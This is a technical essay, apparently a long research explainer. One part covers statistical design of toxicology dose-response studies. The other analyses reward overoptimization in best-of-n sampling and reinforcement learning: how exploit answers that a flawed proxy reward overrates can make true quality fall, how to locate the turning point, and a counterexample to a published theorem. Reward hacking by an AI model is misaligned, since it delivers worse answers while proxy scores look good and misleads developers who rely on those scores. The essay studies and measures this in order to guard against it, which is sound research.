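Robust designs usually need more doses. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, studied S-shaped curves whose true midpoint might be up to 20 times higher or lower than expected and whose steepness might be wrong by a factor of 4.5. The best design for the expected curve has four dose levels, including the control, and its average efficiency over this range is 47%. They recommend ten levels, with 19.6% of the observations at the control, 19.6% at the highest feasible dose and 7.6% at each of eight doses in between,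 each about 2.7 times the one before. This design's average efficiency is 73%, and its efficiency is 87% if the original guess was right. A Bayesian design with 16 levels did no better on average. They warn that the usual designs fail for nonmonotonic curves, so these exact doses wouldn't suit an inverted U.

Toxicologists seldom use any of these methods. *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments* (Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the dose-response figures that three toxicology journals published in 2021. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider cite this review as evidence that almost no studies used optimal designs. Most researchers used simple schemes, such as multiplying each dose by a fixed factor to get the next.

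### Learning the curve in stages

An experimenter can use a first experiment to design the next one instead of guessing. Cui, Collins and colleagues (2025) tried this with sea urchin embryos in *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* Over nine days in the summer of 2022, a toxicologist tested 8,163 embryos at doses chosen by experience. The team then calculated an optimal design from the fitted curve and used it on 2,070 embryos in December.

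The December curve fitted the data poorly. The estimated dose that disrupts development in half of the embryos fell from about 12 to about 1.2 in the experiment's units. Cui and colleagues suspect that the sea urchins had changed genetically between summer and winter. If so, the design was optimal for a population that differed genetically from the one tested in December.

In 2024 the team tried two more designs, which allowed for the differences among the nine summer curves. The estimates of the same dose were about 13 and 18, much closer to the original estimate. But when the team calculated how well all four designs would estimate the whole curve, the toxicologist's original design was the best under every set of estimated parameters they assumed. They again suggest genetic change as the most plausible reason, but that seems wrong because each comparison assumes the same parameters for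 every design. A more likely explanation is that the 2024 designs reserved 43–45% of the embryos for the control and a dose meant to kill every embryo that received it. The team had also optimized these designs to complement the summer data, not to work alone.

### Litters

The formulas above count independent observations, and pups from the same mother are not independent. They share genes and a womb, so they tend to respond alike. Fox, Hogan and Davis (2016), in *Dose-Response Modeling with Summary Data from Developmental Toxicity Studies*, measure the problem with the design effect, the true variance of a group's result divided by the variance it would have if all the pups were independent. For litters of n pups whose responses have a correlation of ρ, it is approximately

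1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With 12 pups per litter and a correlation of 0.1 between littermates, the design effect is 2.1, so 300 pups from 25 litters provide about as much information as 143 independent pups. Measuring more pups per litter helps less and less, and at this correlation a litter can never provide more information than 10 independent pups. Total information can still grow without limit as litters are added.

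Fox and colleagues estimated design effects in 241 dose groups of mice, rats and rabbits, and found that values of 2 or 3 were close to or slightly above the averages. The design effect tended to be larger in groups with more malformed offspring, which are often the high-dose groups. In the 19 studies they analyzed in detail, the controls had 21 to 30 litters, but some high-dose groups had as few as 7 litters and 25 live fetuses. Precision can therefore be worst at the highest doses.

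Treating fetuses from the same litter as independent makes reversals look more convincing than they are. Fox and colleagues excluded a study of the drug nitrofurazone because it was clearly nonmonotonic, with malformation rates of 2.3%, 5.8%, 0.5%, 3.8% and 9.3% as dose increased. Assuming 250 fetuses per group, the drop from 5.8% to 0.5% would be 3.4 standard errors if fetuses were independent, but only 2.4 with a design effect of 2. Since this is the largest drop in a study chosen for its odd shape, 2.4 standard errors is not strong evidence of a reversal. Excluding the study was reasonable for a comparison of rising curves, but if researchers routinely exclude such studies, their collections of data will contain few reversals.

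### Positive controls

When a study finds no effect, the substance may be harmless or the study may have been unable to detect the harm. A positive control, a group that receives a substance already known to cause the effect, helps distinguish these possibilities. In the Ames test, for example, this substance is a mutagen. If the positive control shows no effect either, something was wrong with the animals, the measurements or the procedure, and the negative result for the test substance is little evidence that it is harmless. In CLARITY-BPA, rats given a synthetic estrogen served as the positive control.

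A positive control shows only that a study can detect effects roughly as large as the control's. Suppose each group has 10 animals and the response has a standard deviation of 20% of its average. The difference between two groups then has a standard error of about 9%. A positive control that raises the response by 50% will almost always be significant, but a substance that raises it by 10% will be significant only about one time in five. A better positive control would be a lower dose of the control substance, with an effect about as small as the one the researchers hope to find.

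An ordinary positive control also doesn't show that a study could detect a reversal, because it usually consists of one or two doses with a strong effect. To show this, researchers would need a substance with a known inverted U, tested at the same number of doses as the substance under study. Caffeine would be a reasonable choice in a study of how much mice move. If the study missed caffeine's downturn, its failure to find one for another substance would not be informative.

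### Few people at the highest exposures

Epidemiologists can't assign doses, so their study designs depend on the exposures people happen to have. Usually most people have moderate exposures and very few have extreme ones. If exposure follows a normal distribution, a study of 1,000 people will include about 23 who are more than two standard deviations above the average and only one or two who are more than three above it.

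Estimates at the top of the range are therefore imprecise. For a quadratic fitted to such data, the variance of the fitted curve at z standard deviations from the average exposure is approximately

(σ²/N) × [1 + z² + (z² − 1)²/2].

The bracket is 1.5 at the average exposure and 42 at z = 3, so the confidence band is more than five times as wide at z = 3. Few people have exposures that high, and each person at z = 3 has 14 times the average leverage, so a single one can noticeably tilt the end of the curve. An experimenter could add animals at that dose, but an epidemiologist would have to recruit highly exposed people, who may also differ from everyone else in their work, health or income.

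In the study of creativity and AI use mentioned earlier, about 71 workers reported very light AI use and at most 18 reported very heavy use. If creativity scores vary equally in both groups, the heavy users' average has about twice the standard error of the light users' average. A single score that was three standard deviations too low would reduce the heavy users' average by 0.17 standard deviations, but the light users' average by only 0.04.

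*Optimal designs for health risk assessments using fractional polynomial models* (Casero-Alonso, López-Fidalgo and Wong, 2022) repeats a long-standing warning that ordinary polynomials tend to fit poorly at extreme values. It uses fractional polynomials, which also allow logarithms and fractional or negative powers, and so can follow more shapes without needing many terms. Another common choice is a cubic spline, which can bend after its last knot. Only the few people beyond that knot determine how it bends, so its confidence band often widens sharply there. Many epidemiologists prefer a restricted spline, which has to be a straight line beyond the outermost knots. The band is then much narrower, but because of this assumption rather than the data. If the last knot is at the 95th percentile of exposure, as is common, the fitted curve cannot have a turning point among the 5% of people with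 the highest exposures.

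## Best-of-n sampling and errors in the highest-scored answers

Best-of-n sampling always selects from the reference policy's answers, so a researcher with enough of them, each with a proxy reward and a gold label, can use the same set to estimate the gold reward for any n. Larger values of n require more answers, because the estimate increasingly depends on the few with the highest proxy rewards.

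### One function behind the whole curve

Let g(u) be the average gold reward of reference-policy answers at proxy quantile u. For example, g(0.99) is the average for answers that outscore 99% of the other answers to the same prompt. The best of n answers has a quantile with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average gold reward under best-of-n is

G(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The proxy reward affects G(n) only through how it ranks answers to the same prompt. Doubling every proxy reward or adding a different constant for each prompt therefore leaves G(n) unchanged, as does the constant error in Wahi's counterexample. A bonus for only some answers, such as long ones, changes the ranking and can cause a decline.

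Take g(u) = u − 0.5u⁹⁹ as an example. The first term describes a perfect proxy, for which a higher quantile always means a better answer. The second term is negligible for most answers (about 0.00001 at u = 0.9) but reaches 0.5 at the very top. As a result, g rises to 0.95 at u = 0.961 and then falls to 0.5 at u = 1. Since the average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k),

G(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 99).

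| n | Average gold reward G(n) | Delivered answers from the top 1% by proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.781 | 4% | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.872 | 14% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.788 | 47% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.739 | 63% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.544 | nearly 100% | 5.9 |

The gold reward peaks at n = 15, even though this proxy would pass most ordinary checks. Under the reference policy, g(u) and u have a correlation of 0.99. If every answer's gold reward were exactly g(u), the proxy would also rank two random answers correctly about 99% of the time. Both figures are averages over all answers, 96% of which lie below the quantile where g starts to fall.

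A low correlation is no more informative about the turning point. Answers with the same proxy quantile usually differ in gold reward, which lowers the correlation between individual scores but doesn't change g or G. If g(u) = 0.5 + 0.1u and individual gold rewards vary widely around it, the correlation could be close to zero, yet gold reward would keep rising with n.

### Where the turning point comes

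Treat n as a continuous number. The derivative of n·uⁿ⁻¹ with respect to n is n·uⁿ⁻¹(1/n + log u), so the slope of the gold reward curve is

G′(n) = average of g(U)(1/n + log U) under best-of-n,

where U is the quantile of the delivered answer. At the turning point this average is zero. In the example, the condition becomes 1/(n + 1)² = 49.5/(n + 99)², which gives n ≈ 15.2.

Since log U averages −1/n, the bracket averages zero and G′(n) is the covariance between g(U) and log U. Increasing n therefore helps as long as, among the answers that best-of-n selects, those with higher proxy quantiles tend to be better. The reference policy's typical answers matter less as n grows.

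A simple model of an exploit shows how early the turn can come. Suppose a share q of the reference policy's answers exploits a flaw in the proxy. These answers get the highest proxy rewards but have a gold reward of zero, and the proxy ranks all the other answers perfectly, with g(u) = u. Then

G(n) = n/(n + 1) × (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹,

which peaks at n ≈ 1/√q. If one answer in a thousand is an exploit, the turning point is about 31. If one in a million is, the turning point is about 1,000.

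The square root arises because drawing one more answer raises the average quantile by about 1/n², but raises the share of exploits among the delivered answers by about q, whatever n is. The two amounts are equal when n is about 1/√q. At that point, exploits make up about 3% of delivered answers if q is one in a thousand, and 0.1% if q is one in a million, so a developer who read a few dozen delivered answers could easily find nothing wrong.

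### Whether the curve can turn more than once

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues present a theorem that would make the turning point much easier to find. It covers selection methods with a single parameter, such as n in best-of-n, that makes high-proxy answers more likely as it increases. Under the theorem, if gold reward is bounded, its expected value has at most one extremum, either a peak or a trough. A developer who saw expected gold reward rise and then fall would know that every larger n is worse.

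They distinguish four shapes, according to whether g slopes up or down at the lowest and highest quantiles.

| Slope of g at u = 0 | Slope of g at u = 1 | Predicted gold reward as n increases | Khalaf and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement |
| Up | Down | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Down | Up | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
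| Down | Down | Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

The theorem is false as stated. Adding u⁹⁹⁹⁹ to the earlier example gives g(u) = u − 0.5u⁹⁹ + u⁹⁹⁹⁹, which always lies between 0 and 1.5 and so meets the theorem's condition on gold reward. This could describe a proxy that overrates many of its top 4% of answers but gives its very highest scores to outstanding ones. The gold reward is now

G(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 99) + n/(n + 9,999).

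It rises to 0.873 at n = 15, falls to 0.626 at n = 640 and then rises again. It climbs back above 0.873 at n ≈ 5,750 and reaches 1.005 at n = 10,000.

The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. Under Karlin's theorem, averaging a function that doesn't depend on n over distributions like these cannot add sign changes as n varies. The proof applies this to the product g(u)(1/n + log u), which for any given n changes sign once as u increases, from negative to positive. But the product contains n, so the theorem doesn't apply. The step would also wrongly imply that gold reward can never rise and then fall, since the theorem preserves the order of the signs and G′ could only go from negative to positive.

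The missing condition is that g itself turns at most once. Integrating by parts gives

G′(n) = ∫₀¹ g′(u) uⁿ (−log u) du,

where only uⁿ depends on n. Suppose g rises up to a quantile u\* and falls beyond it. Dividing the integral by u\*ⁿ doesn't change its sign, but replaces uⁿ with (u/u\*)ⁿ. As n increases, this factor shrinks below u\*, where g′ is positive, and grows above u\*, where g′ is negative. The integral divided by u\*ⁿ therefore keeps decreasing, so it can cross zero only once, from positive to negative.

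Karlin's theorem also applies to this version of the integral, so G can never turn more often than g. In the counterexample, g turns twice, at quantiles of 0.961 and 0.9995, and G also turns twice. Khalaf and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 slides still state the theorem without any condition on how often the true reward turns.

The slopes at the two ends of g don't determine the shape of G(n) either. For example, g(u) = u(1 − u) slopes up at the bottom and down at the top, so according to the table G(n) should rise and then fall. But G(n) is 1/6 at both n = 1 and n = 2 and falls to 0.15 at n = 3, with no initial rise. Best-of-n starts at n = 1, where G(n) depends on the whole of g, not just its slope at the lowest quantile.

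Nobody knows how often g changes direction more than once in practice. It could happen if a proxy has several flaws that affect different shares of the answers. It could also happen if g changes direction once for each prompt but at different quantiles, because the average over prompts can then have several peaks.

Stopping at the first decline is therefore risky, though often reasonable. In the counterexample, a developer who stops at n = 15 would need more than 5,700 answers per prompt to do better. The risk is greater if gold reward falls from the start, because the theorem itself allows such a curve to recover. Khalaf's team found some such curves, where gold reward fell or stayed flat at low and moderate n and then rose suddenly.

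### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Because n must be a whole number, best-of-n offers only coarse control at low optimization pressure. The KL divergences for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.19 and 0.43 nats. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean μ for each prompt, then keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward. A developer can set μ to any positive number, which allows finer control. The probability that the kept answer's proxy-reward quantile is below u is u·exp(−μ(1 − u)).

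Best-of-Poisson also comes very close to the tilted policy. If the proxy reward is the quantile itself and both policies achieve the same average quantile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy. A developer can therefore get nearly the best possible tradeoff between proxy quantile and KL divergence without training the model.

To find the turning point, they propose an algorithm called HedgeTune:

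1. Collect reference-policy answers with both proxy and gold rewards.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its quantile.
3. For a candidate n, use these answers to estimate the average of g(U)(1/n + log U) under best-of-n.
4. Search for the n at which this average is zero, and round it to a whole number.

HedgeTune also works for Best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). When λ is zero, it has the same distribution as the reference policy, and when λ is very large, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. A developer can keep n fixed and adjust λ instead.

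The algorithm relies on G having only one turning point. In the counterexample, G′ is zero at both n ≈ 15 and n ≈ 640, so a search that started in the wrong place could return 640, the bottom of the dip. Bisection, one of the suggested search methods, needs G′ to have opposite signs at the two ends of its range. But G′ is positive at both n = 1 and n = 1,000 in the counterexample, so bisection might find no turning point. Plotting the whole estimated curve would avoid both mistakes.

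According to the slides, HedgeTune needs only a "small set" of proxy and true reward pairs. Whether a small set is enough depends on how rare the harmful answers are. Suppose one answer in a thousand is an exploit, so that the turning point is at 31. A random sample of 1,000 labeled answers would contain no exploits 37% of the time, and would then give HedgeTune no evidence of a turning point. The team's tests used far more data. The largest had 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, or about 10 million gold scores, which was practical only because a reward model supplied the scores.

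In one of these tests, the team generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They used a reward model's scores as the gold reward and built a proxy that matched it except among the top-scored summaries, where they reversed the order. Gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n passed about 50. This is a favorable test, since the team gave the proxy a single flaw and chose where to put it.

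The test with 800 prompts is more realistic. The team trained small proxy models (44 million parameters) on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by the gold reward model. In half of the training sets, they added random errors to 25% of the labels. Gold reward rose and then fell as n increased even without these errors, but the pattern was more pronounced with them and with fewer comparisons. With some proxies, gold reward fell from the start, so n = 1 was best. Where gold reward peaked, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same height and then stayed almost flat as n increased.

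The conference slides also report tests on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions, with proxy models of up to 8 billion parameters. Tuning reduced the damage there too, so the problem isn't confined to tiny reward models. The gold reward for an exam question is whether the answer is correct, so a developer with an answer key can calibrate n much more easily than for open-ended tasks.

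### Errors at the top and errors elsewhere

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, studied which proxy errors do the most damage. In their theoretical model, gold reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the proxy rearranges the answers without changing the overall distribution of scores. For a tilted policy with penalty β, the expected gold reward is then

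∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du.

This is the best-of-n formula with exponential weights instead of n·uⁿ⁻¹. With β = 0.1, an error at the top quantile counts about 22,000 times as much as an equal error at the bottom. The KL divergence depends only on β, so two proxies can produce the same divergence but very different gold rewards.

Zhang and colleagues compared proxies that reverse the order of the best answers with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. The next table shows how each kind of error affects best-of-n.

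| n | Perfect proxy | Top 10% in reverse order | Bottom 90% in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A proxy that reverses the order of the bottom 90% of answers ends up performing almost as well as a perfect one. This supports the paper's conclusion that ranking the best answers correctly is enough for effective optimization, but only once optimization pressure is high enough. Gold reward falls at first with this proxy, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would stay at n = 1, with a gold reward of 0.50.

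Reversing the top 10% causes only a small loss. The gold reward peaks at about 0.93 and falls only toward 0.90, because the answer with the highest proxy reward is still better than 90% of the others. The gold reward collapses only if poor answers get the highest scores, as in the exploit example. The model also assumes that all answers of the same quality get the same proxy reward. Real proxies can give a good answer and a bad one the same score, so g has to be an average.

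The team then tried to make its proxy rewards, which were rubrics written by GPT-4.1, more accurate among the best answers. To refine a rubric, they showed GPT-4.1 two answers to the prompt and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the most diverse set came from a wider range of strong models. They used each kind of rubric to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning.

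The first two columns of results give the share of answer pairs that each rubric ranked in the same order as the judge, with ties counted as errors. The other two columns give results for models trained on medical prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with rubrics from experts.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, better answers | Accuracy, worse answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
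|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on better answers and slightly less accurate on worse ones, and the trained model did better, as the theory predicts. However, the gain in win rate is only about two standard errors, counting just the variation among 1,000 test prompts. The other comparisons are harder to interpret because using four pairs instead of one improved accuracy on both better and worse answers.

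GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and acted as the judge for the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that differences between judges would not affect the results, but the win rates may therefore not reflect what people would prefer. The HealthBench scores are better evidence in this respect, and they improved in a similar pattern. When the team extended training, models trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics declined only late in training. Scoring the best answers more accurately seems to have delayed the decline but not prevented it.

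### Why top answers are hard to obtain

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers, and random comparisons contain very little information about differences among the best answers. Among 10,000 random pairs of reference-policy answers, about 100 have both answers in the best 10%, and only about one has both in the best 1%. Larger data sets help, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures by how much in an experiment that included best-of-n.

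Drawing more answers from the reference policy is an inefficient way to fill this gap. It takes 100 draws on average to get one answer from the best 1%, and someone still has to identify it. The proxy isn't a reliable way to do that, because it is least trustworthy for the best answers.

Developers can instead take excellent answers from a stronger model, but these differ from the reference policy's answers in style as well as quality, so a reward model may learn to reward the style. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such answers to 5,000 from the model they were training, a conventional reward model wasn't more useful. They acknowledge that other teams succeeded with much more data, up to 20 million samples. Rubrics probably need fewer examples because a written criterion, such as whether an answer recommends an urgent scan, leaves out most of the style.

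### Estimating every n from one pool

The obvious way to estimate G(n) is to draw n answers, keep the one with the highest proxy reward, measure its gold reward, and repeat. With 100 repetitions at each power of two from 1 to 1,024, this takes 204,700 answers per prompt. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering model that can search the web, gives a more efficient method that reuses one pool of N answers to estimate G(n) for every n up to N.

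The method averages over all the groups of n answers that the pool contains, without having to list them. Sort the answers by proxy reward, with rank 1 the lowest. The answer at rank i is the best in its group if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight in the average is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of G(n) is the weighted sum of the gold rewards. It is unbiased, because every group of n answers in the pool is a fair sample of what best-of-n would see.

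Suppose a pool has four answers whose gold rewards, in order of increasing proxy reward, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives an estimate of 0.58. The estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4 are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.40. Four answers are enough to produce an inverted U, but its falling side depends almost entirely on the one answer with the highest proxy reward.

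Larger pools have the same weakness at high n. A pool of 8,192 answers contains just eight separate groups of 1,024, and averaging over all the overlapping groups adds only a little more information. At n = 1,024, the answer with the highest proxy reward has a weight of 12.5%, and the top 23 answers have 95% of the weight. If gold rewards vary equally and independently among the top answers, the estimate is as precise as an average of about 15 labels. The other 8,000 or so answers mainly help identify the top ones, so a researcher with few gold labels would do better to use them on the top answers.

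The pooled curve's smoothness can also make it look more accurate than it is. Estimates at neighboring values of n use nearly the same answers with slightly different weights, so their errors are nearly the same. In a pool of 8,192, the weight of the highest-scored answer grows from 12.5% at n = 1,024 to 50% at n = 4,096 and 100% at n = 8,192. If that answer is unusually bad, the curve can bend smoothly downward over the whole range. An analyst who treated the estimates as independent measurements could mistake the bend for strong evidence of a decline.

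The method also can't correct a poor gold reward. *WebGPT* uses a second reward model, trained on separate data, to account for overoptimization of the first. This exposes errors specific to the first model's training data. But if both models learned to overrate the same kind of answer, the estimated curve could keep rising after true performance had started to fall.

Adding prompts reduces the uncertainty caused by gold reward varying from one prompt to another, which a larger pool of answers for each prompt can't do. With 819,200 answers, a researcher could have 8,192 for each of 100 prompts or 1,024 for each of 800. Both choices contain 800 separate groups of 1,024. The larger pools allow more overlapping groups, which reduces the noise from individual answers. But the smaller pools cover eight times as many prompts, so they are better if variation between prompts is the main source of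 uncertainty.

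## True reward as a function of KL divergence

The number of answers per prompt measures optimization pressure only in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, researchers usually plot gold reward against KL divergence instead. For best-of-n, changing the axis from n to KL divergence doesn't affect how many times the curve changes direction, because the divergence always rises with n. Khalaf and colleagues extend their results to KL divergence in the same way.

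### The experiment behind the curves

The best-known curves of this kind come from Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer always marked as better. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They left out two even smaller proxies, which predicted the gold model's labels little better than chance.

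The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that answered a broad mix of written instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy by best-of-n, with n up to 60,000 (a KL divergence of 10 nats), and by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. They don't report how many gold scores this took, but estimating the whole best-of-n curve from one pool of answers requires up to 60,000 gold scores per prompt. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the reference policy averages 0 and the variance is 1.

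### Two formulas and their turning points

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward over the reference policy closely followed

R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

Each method has its own fitted values of a and b. In both formulas, a larger a means more benefit from optimization and a larger b means an earlier and lower peak. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but that version extrapolated much worse.

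The slope of the best-of-n formula is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the location of the maximum, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the value of d at the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. It therefore reaches zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak. At four times the peak's KL divergence, where the best-of-n gain has fallen to zero, the reinforcement learning formula still gives 61% of its maximum gain.

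The next table works out the best-of-n formula for a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.22 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

The curve is almost flat near its peak. Any n between about 240 and 11,000 gives a gain within 0.03 of the maximum, and at n = 60,000 the gain is only 7% below it. If the gold scores of delivered answers have a standard deviation of 1, a developer would need about 11,000 independent gold labels at each of n = 256 and n = 1,400 to separate the two averages by two standard errors. There is little reason to collect that many, since n = 256 gives 98% of the maximum gain with less than a fifth of the computation.

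A flat top also makes the turning point hard to locate. Raising b by 10% moves it from 1,400 answers to about 480, and lowering b by 10% moves it to about 6,100. The turning point in the reinforcement learning formula is also sensitive to b, because it depends exponentially on a/b. If a/b is 2.15, the turning point is at 10 nats, and a 10% error in b would put it at about 7 or 16.

### Predicting beyond the fitted range

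Gao and colleagues tested their formulas on data outside the fitted range. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), so they predicted the results from 6 to 10 nats before collecting them. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients at low divergences and extrapolated to higher ones, but they claim an advance prediction only for best-of-n.

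The formula's predictions were judged accurate from plots. Accurate predictions are better evidence than a good fit alone, but a 60-fold increase in n raises d by only 29%. The test also stops well short of the point where the formula predicts that the whole gain disappears.

The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fit every proxy, while *b* fell as proxies grew, so true reward peaked at a higher KL divergence with larger proxies. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

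Fitting either formula cannot show that a peak exists, because both formulas have one whenever b is positive, even if the true curve only levels off. The best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d, so it can produce false peaks, as other quadratic fits can. Suppose the true gain is 1 − exp(−d), which keeps rising toward 1. The least-squares fit over values of d from 0 to 3 has a = 0.76 and b = 0.157. It stays within 0.07 of the true curve but peaks at 5.9 nats, or about 1,000 answers per prompt. An analyst could guard against this by also fitting a formula that levels off and checking whether gold reward measured past the supposed peak is lower.

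### Comparing methods by proxy reward

Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence because a model can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, such as its choice between equally good phrasings. Such changes add divergence without adding any optimization. A small, targeted change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence. So if true reward peaks at 20 nats under reinforcement learning and at 6 under best-of-n, that alone doesn't make reinforcement learning the safer method.

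The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger increase in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but its gold reward later reaches a higher peak. A developer could therefore use a best-of-n experiment, which requires no training, to estimate roughly how much proxy reward is too much. That estimate would be less reliable for training with a KL penalty, because the penalty raised proxy reward at a given divergence in these experiments without measurably raising gold reward.

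The reinforcement learning formula also suggests how much true reward a developer could gain by collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during optimization. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of d and has the same a and b, the total gain is d(a − b log d + b log k), which peaks at k times the original d. Gao and colleagues derive this from simplifying assumptions that they had not tested.

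### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the achievable gain, which they found grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget.

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a share p of all possible answers suits any given prompt. They prove that no method can gain more than

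σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is a general limit on how far a policy can shift a normally distributed reward at a given divergence. The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The developer can at best pick the highest-reward answer of those 2pM, and the highest of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above average.

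The budget K should therefore grow in proportion to log(pM). The developer wastes data if the budget is smaller and risks overoptimization if it is larger. Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n, doubling the number of comparisons justifies roughly doubling n.

The rule describes how the budget grows but doesn't give a usable value for it, partly because p is unknown in practice. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that nearly reaches their upper limit, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, these equal 6.7 and 13.3 nats, which correspond to about 2,100 and 1.6 million answers per prompt.

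The theory does not predict a fall either. The proxy in their construction is the best possible estimate of gold reward from the comparisons, so its average always equals the average gold reward. A larger budget therefore never lowers the gain, which levels off. The warning about overoptimization depends on trained reward models being worse than this ideal. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) includes such errors in a bound for soft best-of-n. Stronger selection is better when the proxy is perfect, but otherwise some intermediate strength balances the gain against the proxy's error. The strength that optimizes the bound may differ from the actual turning point.

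To test their formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained ten copies of the smallest proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts and found the highest average gold reward for any n up to 8,192. Finally, they fitted straight lines to these peaks, using four functions of M.

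| Function of M | R², exact labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly favor slow, logarithmic growth, but for this proxy they don't distinguish log M from √(log M). No data set of this kind could easily do so, because a straight line relating the two functions has an R² of about 0.998 for M between 600 and 300,000. With the larger proxies and exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

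Each proxy trained on 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gain from more comparisons may therefore come partly from more varied prompts. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't directly test whether the best KL budget grows with log M.

Aouad and colleagues chose the best n on the same 128 prompts that they used to measure its gain. This biases the peak upward, as choosing the highest of several noisy estimates generally does. At n = 8,192, the estimate depends on 128 gold scores, one per prompt. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.09. If two values of n were equally good and their estimates had independent errors of that size, the higher estimate would be too high by 0.05 on average. The true bias is probably smaller because the estimates are far from independent.

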